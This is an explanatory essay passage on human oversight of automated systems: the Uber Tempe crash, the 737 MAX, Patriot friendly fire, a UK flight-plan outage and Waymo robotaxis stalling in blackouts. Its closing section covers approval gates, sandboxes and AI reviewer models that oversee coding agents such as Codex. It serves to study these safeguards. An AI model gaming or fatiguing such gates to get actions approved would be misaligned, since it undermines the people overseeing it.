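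This made the situation harder for the captain to understand, but it probably did not change the outcome, because BEA thought it was doubtless too late to recover by then. The nose-up inputs in the first minute mattered more, and BEA linked them to surprise, stress and a lack of practice at flying by hand at high altitude.

In BEA's safety model, pilots stabilise the flight path first and look for the cause afterwards, much as Stanton's operator can stop the pump before finding out why it overheated. The aircraft was flying steadily when the autopilot disconnected, and moderate inputs would have kept it close to level flight. If the pilots had held it steady, they would probably have had far more than a minute to identify the fault. Pulling the nose up used up that time, so how long they had depended partly on what they did in the first few seconds.

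### The Uber crash in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the automation. The details below come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

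Uber's engineers worried about false alarms, in which the software would detect a hazard that was not there and make the car brake or swerve violently. They had reason to worry, since sudden braking for no reason can cause a collision from behind. Their solution, called action suppression, worked like this:

1. If avoiding a collision required harder or more abrupt braking than the software's normal limits, the software held back from braking for one second. The limit on deceleration was 7 metres per second squared, or about 0.7 g.
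2. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to notice the danger and take over, but the car gave no alert.
3. If the hazard remained, the software braked up to its limits, provided that this would avoid the collision. If a collision was unavoidable within those limits, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually.

The software would therefore not brake hard just to make a collision less severe. This is how the last six seconds went:

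| Time before impact | Automation | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 s | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | Classifies her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking, with no alert | Looks up at about 1 s |
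| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and begins a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 s | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The shortest of the 520 average takeover times in the driving studies was 0.69 seconds. The operator was already looking at the road again when the alert sounded, so it probably made no difference.

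An alert at the start of the suppression would have come 1.2 seconds before impact. That is well below the average of 2.25 seconds for urgent takeovers, so it might have produced an earlier swerve but probably not a safe one. Immediate hard braking would have helped more. The car had about 22 metres left when the suppression began, and less than four after the one-second wait. Tempe police calculated that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it from 43 mph in about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so if the car had braked immediately, it would probably still have hit her, but much more slowly.

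Volvo had built the car with its own collision warning and emergency braking. These switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two companies expected the radars to interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements and found that its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. The braking alone would have prevented the collision in 17 of the variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done somewhat worse.

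The system had also lost time before the suppression began. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but each time it changed its classification it discarded the record of her movements, so it kept failing to predict that she would walk into the car's path. It also was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. An alert at the first detection would have given the operator a much more reasonable amount of time to respond, but alerting the operator to every uncertain object beside the road would presumably have produced many false alarms.

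The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and concluded that her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip. She said she had been attending to the car's tablet, but its records show no interaction in the 19 minutes before the crash. The NTSB thought an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

Uber's design depended on constant attention from someone who seldom had anything to do. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the automation driving. While the car was moving on public roads that evening, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the centre console. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without incident. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and found that Uber had not done enough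 to guard against it.

False alarms contributed to this crash through the engineers' attempt to prevent false reactions. There is no sign that the operator had learned to ignore alerts. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's movement history when its classification changed and to brake up to its limits even when it could not avoid a collision. It also left Volvo's warning and emergency braking switched on while its own software was driving.

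## When manual control is blocked, missing or too slow for the load

The steering wheel and brakes of Uber's test car worked normally, so an operator who saw the pedestrian early enough could have used them. On some other systems, even an alert and skilled operator can't take over. There are three main reasons, and each suggests a question to ask before an accident:

- Manual control may be blocked, because the automation or the forces on the machine work against the operator. Can an ordinary person move the control, and will it stay where they put it, in the conditions that the failure creates?
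- Manual control may be missing, because no available mode lets a person make the decisions and still gets the job done. If operators distrust the automation, what can they switch to, and does it work in the time they have?
- Manual control may be too slow, because people cannot match the pace that automation has made normal. How much work can the staff on duty do by hand in an hour, and how much arrives in a busy hour?

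### Blocked: the Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa in March 2019. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s, and nobody on board survived. On each flight, a sensor measuring angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air, gave a reading that was far too high and falsely indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall.

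Boeing had equipped the 737 MAX with software called MCAS (the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System), which lowers the nose when the angle of attack seems too high. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency, lists MCAS's reliance on a single sensor among the factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash. MCAS worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, so switching off the autopilot, which is normally how pilots take back control, allowed the faulty system to act.

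The false reading also set off warnings. According to Fortune (2018), the Lion Air pilots had them from a few seconds after take-off until the crash 11 minutes later. One was the stick shaker, which noisily vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* describes a similar start to the Ethiopian flight. As the stick shaker began, the captain's speed display dropped from 170 to 156 knots, and his flight director moved to 10 degrees below the horizon, a cue to lower the nose. A shaking column does not show whether the stall is real. Both crews needed to disregard the warning and keep the nose up, whereas the pilots of Air France 447 needed to believe their stall warning and lower the nose.

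MCAS lowers the nose by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pulling back on the control column moves only the elevators, the hinged panels at the back of the stabiliser, and a badly tilted stabiliser can overpower them. Pilots then have to move the stabiliser itself, which they call trimming. The pilots had three controls relevant to trimming.

| Control | What it does | Limitation |
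|---|---|---|
| Thumb switch on the control column | Moves the stabiliser with an electric motor and interrupts MCAS | MCAS can start again after the pilot lets go |
| Cutout switches | Disable the motor, which stops MCAS | The thumb switch stops working too, and the stabiliser stays where it is |
| Trim wheel | Moves the stabiliser by hand | Takes more force as the air loads increase |

The Lion Air captain repeatedly used the thumb switch to counter MCAS, which worked only as long as he kept doing it. AirInsight describes him struggling to keep the aircraft at about 5,000 feet while the first officer tried to work out what was happening. The first officer then took control, and within seconds the aircraft went into its final dive.

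According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), Boeing had assumed that a crew would deal correctly with such a malfunction within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots did not know the system existed. Boeing's simulator tests never included repeated activations. Drivers in the takeover studies needed almost three seconds on average just to make a first input.

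The Ethiopian pilots had more information, because Boeing had issued instructions after the first crash. They countered only part of the nose-down movement with the thumb switch. About two and a half minutes after take-off, when MCAS had activated twice, the first officer called for the cutout switches. These stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser tilted. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* summarises the cockpit recording, in which both pilots strained to move the trim wheel and said it was not working.

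Speed was one reason the wheel was so hard to turn. The engines had stayed at high power, and the aircraft accelerated towards 340 knots. Air loads rise roughly with the square of speed, so at 340 knots they are about four times as great as at 170 knots, the captain's displayed speed just after take-off. The pilots probably made the wheel even harder to turn by pulling back on the column. This kept the nose from dropping, but it also put a load on the stabiliser that resisted nose-up trim. Easing the pull would have made the wheel easier to turn, but the aircraft would have descended, and it had little height to spare.

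Near the end of the flight, the stabiliser responded briefly to the thumb switch, so the pilots had apparently turned the cutout switches back on. This departed from the procedure but was understandable, because they could not turn the trim wheel by hand and the electric motor had moved the stabiliser earlier. However, MCAS used the same motor. On earlier 737s, pilots could cut off automatic trim separately, but each of the MAX's two cutout switches disabled all electric trim. The pilots therefore could not use the thumb switch without also re-enabling MCAS, which soon lowered the nose again.

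Investigators disagree about how responsible the pilots were for this. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) blames Boeing for, among other things, failing to give pilots procedures on MCAS. According to AIN (2022), the NTSB argued that full use of the thumb switch would have kept the forces on the control column manageable throughout the flight, even after the pilots used the cutout switches. The NTSB also thought the pilots should have disconnected the automatic throttle, which was using the false sensor data and, FlightGlobal reports, failed to reduce power.

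Both sides may be partly right, because manual control was available at first and then became blocked. If the pilots had trimmed the stabiliser back and reduced power before using the cutout switches, they would probably have been able to turn the wheel. Boeing's instructions also put trimming before the cutout, as Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* explains. But the pilots had only a few minutes to do this, with a shaking control column and conflicting airspeed readings. The trim wheel was a usable backup at low speed with the stabiliser nearly in trim, but by the time the pilots needed it, MCAS and high power had made it unusable.

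### Missing: the Patriot friendly-fire incidents, 2003

The US Army's Patriot system uses radar, computers and missiles to shoot down aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew.

Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each launch, as at level 5 of the ten-level scale. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, which corresponds to level 6. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked with Patriot since the late 1970s, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. He argues that Safeguard's logic did not suit Patriot, which operates at lower altitudes, where targets are much easier to confuse.

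When the Army first deployed Patriot, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrived too fast for operators to manage each step of an engagement. Semi-automatic mode was still available in 2003, but it was not practical against ballistic missiles. Automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence a decision to fire, and there was no usable mode between it and semi-automatic.

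After the Tornado incident, commanders tried to improvise one, and the F-18 incident followed:

1. Commanders wanted a second look at each target before firing. They had batteries put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode.
2. Electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track on the radar.
3. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them.
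4. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired.
5. There was no ballistic missile to hit. The Patriot missile's own seeker found the F-18 instead.

Operators could prevent a launch by keeping launchers in standby, but they could not prepare a launcher without also allowing it to fire. The officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. Operators could also abort a missile in flight, and an Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer had not done so. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight and doubted that the crew knew they had fired at an aircraft.

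Hawley says that ballistic missile engagements are often too short for a battery to obtain permission from the Air Force, but neither he nor the public summary of the official review gives the number of seconds available. He also quotes a general's description of the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The description is figurative, but it suggests that crews had to go from doing almost nothing to judging a target very quickly.

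False tracks were a predictable problem because enemy missiles were rare. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. With about 60 Patriot units in the area, the same aircraft could appear on radar many times, giving millions of possible sightings. If there were five million sightings and the system mistook a friendly aircraft for a threat once in every million, it would still produce five false targets, compared with nine real ones.

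How accurate an alarm needs to be depends on what happens before anyone can check it. By Hawley's count, two of 11 Patriot engagements were against friendly aircraft and nine (82%) were against real threats. Operators in most control rooms would be glad to have alarms that accurate, but a refinery alarm usually leads to someone checking a screen, whereas Patriot's automatic mode led to a launch.

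The crews' training made such a check less likely. According to the Defense Science Board, the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Hawley adds that the Army reduced training and crew experience after the Gulf War and relied too much on rote drills. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Because crews had learned to believe the system, the "cry wolf" effect does not explain these incidents.

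Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so he may be inclined to see the incidents as confirmation. But the Defense Science Board also criticised the automatic operating method and called for more operator control. It cited two other causes: the electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft performed very poorly, and Patriot units had weak links with other air defences. There was often not enough data to establish exactly what had gone wrong.

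The Army later added oversight to launch approvals, introduced training scenarios based on the incidents, and taught crews to question the system's identification of a target. But Hawley reported in 2017 that training was not much longer, crews still moved on before becoming fully proficient, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests. The Air Force had also kept the authority to approve Patriot launches.

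Giving up automation entirely would have weakened the defense against enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board judged that eight of the nine engagements of enemy missiles had succeeded and that the ninth probably had. The crews lacked a mode that was fast enough for such engagements but still let someone stop a doubtful launch. Such a mode is hard to design because any pause for a human decision uses up time needed to intercept a real missile.

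### Too slow: the UK flight-plan failure, 2023

On 28 August 2023, NATS, the company that manages air traffic over the UK, lost the ability to process flight plans automatically. Controllers need these plans to know an aircraft's route, its speed and when it should enter their airspace. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure to one valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris.

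The software confused Deauville in France with Devil's Lake in North Dakota, because navigators use the code DVL for both. It calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace before entering it, and shut down to avoid sending corrupt data to controllers. The backup ran the same software, received the same plan and also shut down. Both were out of action within about 20 seconds.

Staff could still enter plans by hand at seven terminals in the Swanwick control centre, which were meant for correcting the few plans that the software rejected. They could process about 60 plans an hour, while the software could process about 800 in a busy period. If all seven terminals were in use, each plan took about seven minutes, and staff would have needed 93 terminals to match the software.

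If plans continue to arrive at the busy rate, the shortfall after t hours is:

shortfall = (800 − 60) × t = 740 × t

| Time since the failure | Plans received | Plans entered by hand | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 800 | 60 | 740 |
| 2 hours | 1,600 | 120 | 1,480 |
| 4 hours | 3,200 | 240 | 2,960 |
| 6 hours | 4,800 | 360 | 4,440 |

The backlog grows by more than 12 plans a minute. Even if no more plans arrived, staff would need over 12 hours to clear the first hour's backlog. By the measure used earlier for alarm floods, the load is 13.3, compared with 12.5 at Milford Haven.

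These figures show what would have happened without any protection. NATS stored flight data for the next four hours, so controllers did not run out immediately. But flights change their routes, speeds and times, and staff had to enter the changes by hand. NATS estimated that after about two hours there would be too many changes to keep up with, so it would need to restrict traffic however much data it had stored.

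The restrictions started at 11:00, about two and a half hours after the failure, with a limit of 360 flights an hour. The limit fell to 60 at 12:30 and to 30 at 13:00. This final limit was half the rate at which staff could enter plans, probably because they also had to update flights already in the air. The restrictions did not cover aircraft from outside Europe and its neighbouring regions, which continued to arrive.

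In its own investigation, NATS found no safety incidents caused by the failure. Restricting traffic acted as a safe state, but the disruption affected more than 700,000 people, and the independent review panel put the total cost at about £75 million to £100 million.

NATS calculated that processing flight plans by hand at 80% of the software's capacity would take about 200 extra staff and cost £10.75 million a year. Even if those staff could prevent all the costs of a failure like the one in 2023, employing them for roughly seven to nine years would cost as much as that failure did. They would still process 160 fewer plans an hour than arrive at busy times, and NATS expected more manual entry to cause more errors. The panel agreed that manual staff on this scale were not justified, though it wanted NATS to look for smaller improvements. The same problem arises wherever a small team backs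 up a large automated operation, as remote staff do for a robotaxi fleet.

Repairing the software faster would have helped much more than a few extra terminals. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, almost six hours after it stopped. Doubling the number of terminals would have allowed staff to enter about 360 more plans in that time, a number the software could process in under half an hour. An on-call engineer took an hour and a half to reach the site, and NATS did not contact the software's manufacturer for more than four hours. The manufacturer estimated that it identified a solution within 30 minutes of the call. The panel also thought that the software should have been able to set the problem plan aside and continue with the rest.

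This case shows a limit on manual capacity that false alarms did not cause. The software wrongly treated a valid plan as corrupt, but staff did not face a stream of alarms that they could doubt or miss. They received an alert immediately and responded to it.

### Separating the alarms from the design

On the 737 MAX, the warnings made a difficult task harder. KNKT found that the Lion Air crew could not effectively manage the combination of multiple alerts, repeated MCAS activations and radio calls. But the warnings alone did not make the aircraft unflyable, since the previous crew also had a continuous stick shaker, used the checklist for a runaway stabiliser and reached Jakarta. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* notes that they did not record the stick shaker or their use of the checklist in the aircraft's log, so the next crew did not know. Fewer warnings would have let the pilots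 pay more attention to trimming and speed, but MCAS would still have lowered the nose and the trim wheel would still have been too heavy at high speed.

In the F-18 incident, the Patriot launcher would not have fired without a false alarm, in this case a false track. That one error led to a launch because the design combined preparation with permission to fire. If the two had been separate steps, the crew would have had a chance to question the track, though their training gave them little reason to.

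In the air traffic failure, alarms may have prolonged the outage, because the log entry showed a problem but did not identify the flight plan responsible. A more informative message might have led engineers to the cause sooner. Alarms did not affect how quickly staff could type, so the shortfall would still have grown by 740 plans an hour until engineers fixed the problem.

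## One supervisor for many machines

The seven terminals at Swanwick were adequate while the software rejected only a few flight plans. Robotaxi companies similarly rely on few cars needing help at once, so that a small team can look after thousands. The cars drive themselves and send a request to a person only when the software has low confidence in what to do. The companies call this remote assistance, and their staff respond to the requests but do not drive the cars.

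### How many machines one person can handle

In 2003 the computer scientists Olsen and Goodrich described a measure called fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a machine can run acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the person then spends on it:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The 1 stands for the machine the person is dealing with at that moment. If a car runs for 59 minutes and then needs one minute of help, one person can supervise 60 cars.

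This works only if each car asks for help just as the person finishes with the one before. In practice, two cars sometimes ask at about the same time and one has to wait. Cummings and colleagues therefore added waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Waiting time includes time in the queue and any time before the person notices that a machine needs help. If the cars in the example wait a minute on average, fan-out falls from 60 to about 30. This correction is hard to apply because waiting time depends on how many cars each person supervises. The harm from waiting also varies, since a drone may be able to circle until someone is free, while a car may be stopped in an intersection.

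In a February 2026 post about its remote staff, Waymo (2026), the leading US robotaxi company, reported a fleet of 3,000 cars and about 70 assistance agents on duty worldwide, or one agent for every 43 cars. The fleet was giving more than 400,000 rides a week, so the agents had an average of about 1.8 minutes available per ride. According to The Verge, Waymo told the US Senate that its agents' exchanges with the cars "typically last only seconds", so the team looks large enough for average demand.

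### When many cars ask at once

Averages don't show what happens when many cars need help for the same reason. The table uses assumed figures for a fleet of 2,500 cars with 70 staff, who each take one minute to answer a request.

| | Normal hour | During a blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Cars that ask once an hour | 2,500 | 1,700 |
| Cars that ask six times an hour | 0 | 800 |
| Requests per minute | 42 | 108 |
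| Staff needed to keep up | 42 | 108 |
| Initial growth of the queue per minute | None | 38 |

In a normal hour, 28 of the 70 staff are free on average. If the cars request help independently of one another, they should need more than 70 staff at once for only about 12 minutes a year, and a manager who looked at the records might well think the team too big. But requests are not independent in a blackout, because hundreds of cars reach dark traffic signals in the same hour.

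The queue grows by 38 cars a minute at first, but the growth slows because a waiting car does not send another request. If staff answer requests in order, the queue levels off at about 550 cars, with an average wait of nearly eight minutes. Roughly 200 of those cars would be outside the blackout, perhaps in other cities, because the whole fleet shares one team.

The result also depends heavily on how long staff take to answer each request. At 30 seconds per request, 54 staff could handle the blackout, but at two minutes, even a normal hour would require 83.

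### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on the Saturday before Christmas. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and stays stopped until they answer. The times below come from Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the state's two robotaxi regulators.

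| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | The first signals go dark, and the cars have no notable trouble with them |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts returning cars to depots because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up efforts to park or recall its cars |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

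Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days after the blackout, says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. A "concentrated spike" in requests then created a backlog, and some cars waited at intersections for an answer, which added to the congestion.

At least three Waymo cars also directly hindered emergency services, according to the county transportation authority, SFCTA. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. City officials struggled to reach the company, and one response took almost an hour. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports that the city made contact only after the mayor phoned personally. At the hearing in March 2026, Waymo said that the surge had also delayed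 answers on its hotline for first responders.

Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. SFCTA describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but only 829 Waymo cars operated in the area during those hours, so many must have stopped more than once. Ordinary traffic caused some of the stops, and the car drove on by itself after more than 96% of all stops.

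CBS News reported 63 cases of cars stopped in intersections, whereas SFCTA reported that someone had to retrieve a car manually 63 times. SFCTA's account fits Waymo's filing, since 63 is just under 4% of 1,593. Some of the retrieved cars were parked out of the way of traffic, so 63 is not the number of blocked intersections. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

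### Too many requests or a lost signal

Early reports pointed instead to lost connectivity. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) noted that the blackout also knocked out mobile networks. Cars that cannot reach remote staff cannot get an answer, however many staff are free. A Waymo spokesperson seemed to support this explanation two days after the blackout, saying in a statement carried by LightSource that the outage's effect on "local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations. Neither Waymo's account the next day nor its January filing mentioned connectivity.

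A complete loss of signal cannot explain everything. Waymo saw requests rise, which means many of them must have reached its staff. In addition, nearly all the long stops ended with the car driving on, though some cars may have resumed when the signal came back.

The published figures do not establish that staff numbers were the whole problem. If each of the 7,000 crossings had needed a one-minute check, spread evenly over six hours, the checks would have occupied about 20 people. For a team of 70 to be overwhelmed, the requests must have bunched together, each must have taken much longer than usual, or fewer staff must have been available. The figure of 70 dates from February 2026, so the number on duty that night could have been different. Waymo's filing does not include the number of requests or the average wait.

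A weak mobile signal could have made the staff shortage worse. If video from a car arrives slowly, an agent needs longer to judge the intersection, and if each request takes twice as long, twice as many staff are needed. Waymo has not explained why trouble started at about 5 pm, when the traffic lights had already been out for five hours. Night was falling, which may have made the cars' perception less certain, and mobile masts running on batteries may have begun to fail.

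Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, partly blamed regulation. He told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without mobile service, but that regulators had required them to have a connection. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, saw no sign of a software failure in the cars and called the event an "operational management failure" (Fortune, 2025). Waymo kept offering rides for almost an hour after requests had surged, which partly supports his view. California regulators questioned Waymo about the blackout but do not appear to have published findings on its cause.

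In the same filing, Waymo said that an internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so that they can act sooner. It said that it can also now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. At the hearing, the company said that it had also given its hotline staff more training and set up a way to handle the most urgent problems first.

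The alert may be the more useful of the two changes because acting early keeps the queue short. At the request rates assumed above, fewer than 200 cars would be waiting after five minutes. Waymo took about 55 minutes to suspend rides on the night of the blackout.

### The strandings of July and November 2026

Waymo's cars blocked San Francisco streets again on 4 July 2026, after more than 100,000 people gathered on the waterfront for fireworks. The reported causes were crowds, gridlock and empty batteries. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes cars that ran out of charge while standing in traffic. Tow trucks could not get through, and some removals took three to four hours, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*.

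None of these accounts lists overloaded remote assistance as a cause, and more agents could not have recharged a battery. But SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) reports that a line of robotaxis at one intersection sat behind a disabled one instead of driving around it. Remote staff might have helped there. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, had noticed robotaxis blocking one another during the December blackout. In a commentary for Stanford CIS, he suggested that such jams may be hard to clear if remote assistance treats each car separately, because staff may have to free certain cars first. Answering requests in the order they arrive could then waste time on cars that have nowhere to go.

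The November strandings had yet another cause. Heavy rain flooded streets on 18 November, and at least five Waymo cars got stuck, according to the mayor. Five cars are far too few to overload a team of 70, unless other cars also needed help. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that one passenger's car stopped at a flooded intersection, and remote staff moved it to the right-hand lane after half an hour of failed attempts. Staff spent that time on one difficult problem, though the passenger's account does not rule out a wait for the right person. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) explains that only a US-based response team could move a stopped car, so fewer than 70 agents could have done this.

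Waymo has also begun to pause service before trouble develops. On 18 July, when a power cut affected traffic signals, Waymo suspended part of its San Francisco service as a precaution, according to World Journal's *Waymo國慶日堵塞交通 掀新一輪無人車監管討論*. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that the company stopped Bay Area service at 4 am on 23 November because a storm was forecast. The pauses probably prevented some strandings, but because of the July pause, that power cut did not fully test the software changes made after December.

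### What regulators require of remote staffing

Neither California nor the federal government appears to require a minimum number of remote staff per car. The California Public Utilities Commission has asked whether it should set a response time for customer support, the staff who talk to passengers. Waymo opposed this in its January filing, arguing that staffing and response times will change as fleets grow and cars need less human help. Such a rule would not cover how long a car waits for remote assistance unless the commission extended it to do so.

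Other California measures deal with the effects of a stranded car. A state law, AB 1777, covers communication with first responders and electronic boundaries that keep robotaxis away from emergency scenes. TuttoTech's *Waymo sospende i robotaxi a San Francisco dopo numerosi blocchi* (2026) mentions fines starting in 2028 for robotaxis that obstruct emergency vehicles. Such fines let companies choose between more staff, better software and earlier pauses, but they may do little about a rare event until it has happened.

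After the July gridlock, Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the state to make companies keep disabled cars out of traffic lanes, share live data and prove through testing that their cars can handle large events. San Francisco has little power to set such rules itself (KQED, *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026).

US Senator Ed Markey questioned seven companies about their remote staff in February 2026. His office found that the companies were setting their own limits on latency, the delay in the connection between a car and its remote staff. Markey planned a bill to set standards for latency, staff qualifications, location and reporting. A latency limit would make little difference in a surge like the one in December, because connection delays are tiny compared with a wait of several minutes in a queue. Waymo gave its latency as about 150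 milliseconds for US centres and 250 for those abroad. A reporting rule could help more if it made companies publish waiting times from their worst days.

### Fewer questions or more staff

Waymo's approach is to have its cars send fewer requests. It introduced the confirmation checks early, when its fleet was smaller, and now says they need to match its current scale. Riggs also argues that less human involvement would make the cars safer. In the worked example, cutting the requests of the 800 affected cars from six an hour to three would reduce the staff needed to 68, just within the team's capacity.

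Whether it is safe to remove this check depends on how often staff tell a car not to go. If they nearly always confirm what the car was about to do, the check resembles a nuisance alarm, and removing it would do little harm. If they catch a dangerous mistake once in every few hundred checks, removing it could lead to someone being injured. Waymo does not appear to have published this figure. It claims its cars cause 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, as Entrepreneur reports, but the cars achieved this with remote staff available to respond to their requests.

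Missy Cummings, who worked on the waiting-time correction to fan-out, sees the blackout as a reason to regulate how companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). One possible rule would require reserve staff. The fleet in the example would then need at least 38 more people on duty, an increase of 54%, and they would have little to do on most days. NATS rejected a large manual reserve for much the same reason. Demand could also exceed the reserve. If each of the 800 cars needed help twelve times an hour instead of six, the fleet would need 188 staff.

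Still, reserve staff can help with problems nobody has foreseen, which a software fix cannot do. Marking a region as blacked out reduces questions about dark signals, but it does not help with floodwater or a crowd leaving a fireworks show. Staff trained for other work at the company could perhaps fill in during a surge at a much lower cost than a permanent reserve, if they practised often enough to be quick. Hurried answers are also risky. The companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff, but his office says that an NTSB investigation of a Waymo incident casts doubt on this.

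Taking cars off the road reduces demand without either change. If Waymo had parked all 800 affected cars in the example before they sent requests for help, the remaining 1,700 would have kept only about 28 staff busy. Riders would have lost the service, possibly when they most needed it, and the company would have had to find somewhere to put the cars. A pause also has to come early, because by the end of the fireworks on 4 July, the robotaxis were stuck in the same traffic as the tow trucks sent to remove them.

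## Approval requests from AI agents as an alarm flood

An AI coding agent waiting for permission to run a command is in much the same position as a Waymo car waiting at a dark traffic signal for a person to confirm that it can go. An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that works through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or command line. Software developers use coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to write and test programs. A wrong command can delete files or expose passwords, so the agents request approval for some of their actions. When requests come too often, people start approving them without paying much attention, a problem called approval fatigue.

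### How an approval gate works

An approval gate holds back an action until a person has decided on it:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as deleting a folder.
2. A filter estimates the risk. It may be a simple list of permitted commands, or a second language model that gives each action a score from 0 to 100.
3. If the score is below a threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the agent waits while a person approves or refuses it.

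Referring the decision to a person is called escalation. A low threshold for escalation catches more dangerous actions but also produces more needless requests, as with a smoke detector. Many agents run in a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that the sandbox determines where Codex can write files and whether it can reach the network. Codex needs permission to go beyond those limits, and the user can grant it once or for the rest of the session.

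An agent's approval request is harder to ignore than a nuisance alarm. A control-room operator can ignore the alarm and keep working, but the agent's task stops until someone answers, and the quickest answer is usually to approve.

### How many requests concern harmless actions

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions Codex took inside OpenAI. A second AI model reviewed the actions that would otherwise have needed a person's approval.

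| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox with no review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, after which Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

A person reviewing all 720 requests at ten seconds each would have spent two hours and found seven actions to stop, or one every 17 minutes. Strictly speaking, the other 713 requests were nuisance alarms, because Codex did need to leave the sandbox. As warnings of danger, though, 99% of the requests were false, compared with 91% of the alarms in the earlier worked example. The exact share is uncertain because it depends on the reviewing model's judgement, which can be wrong in either direction.

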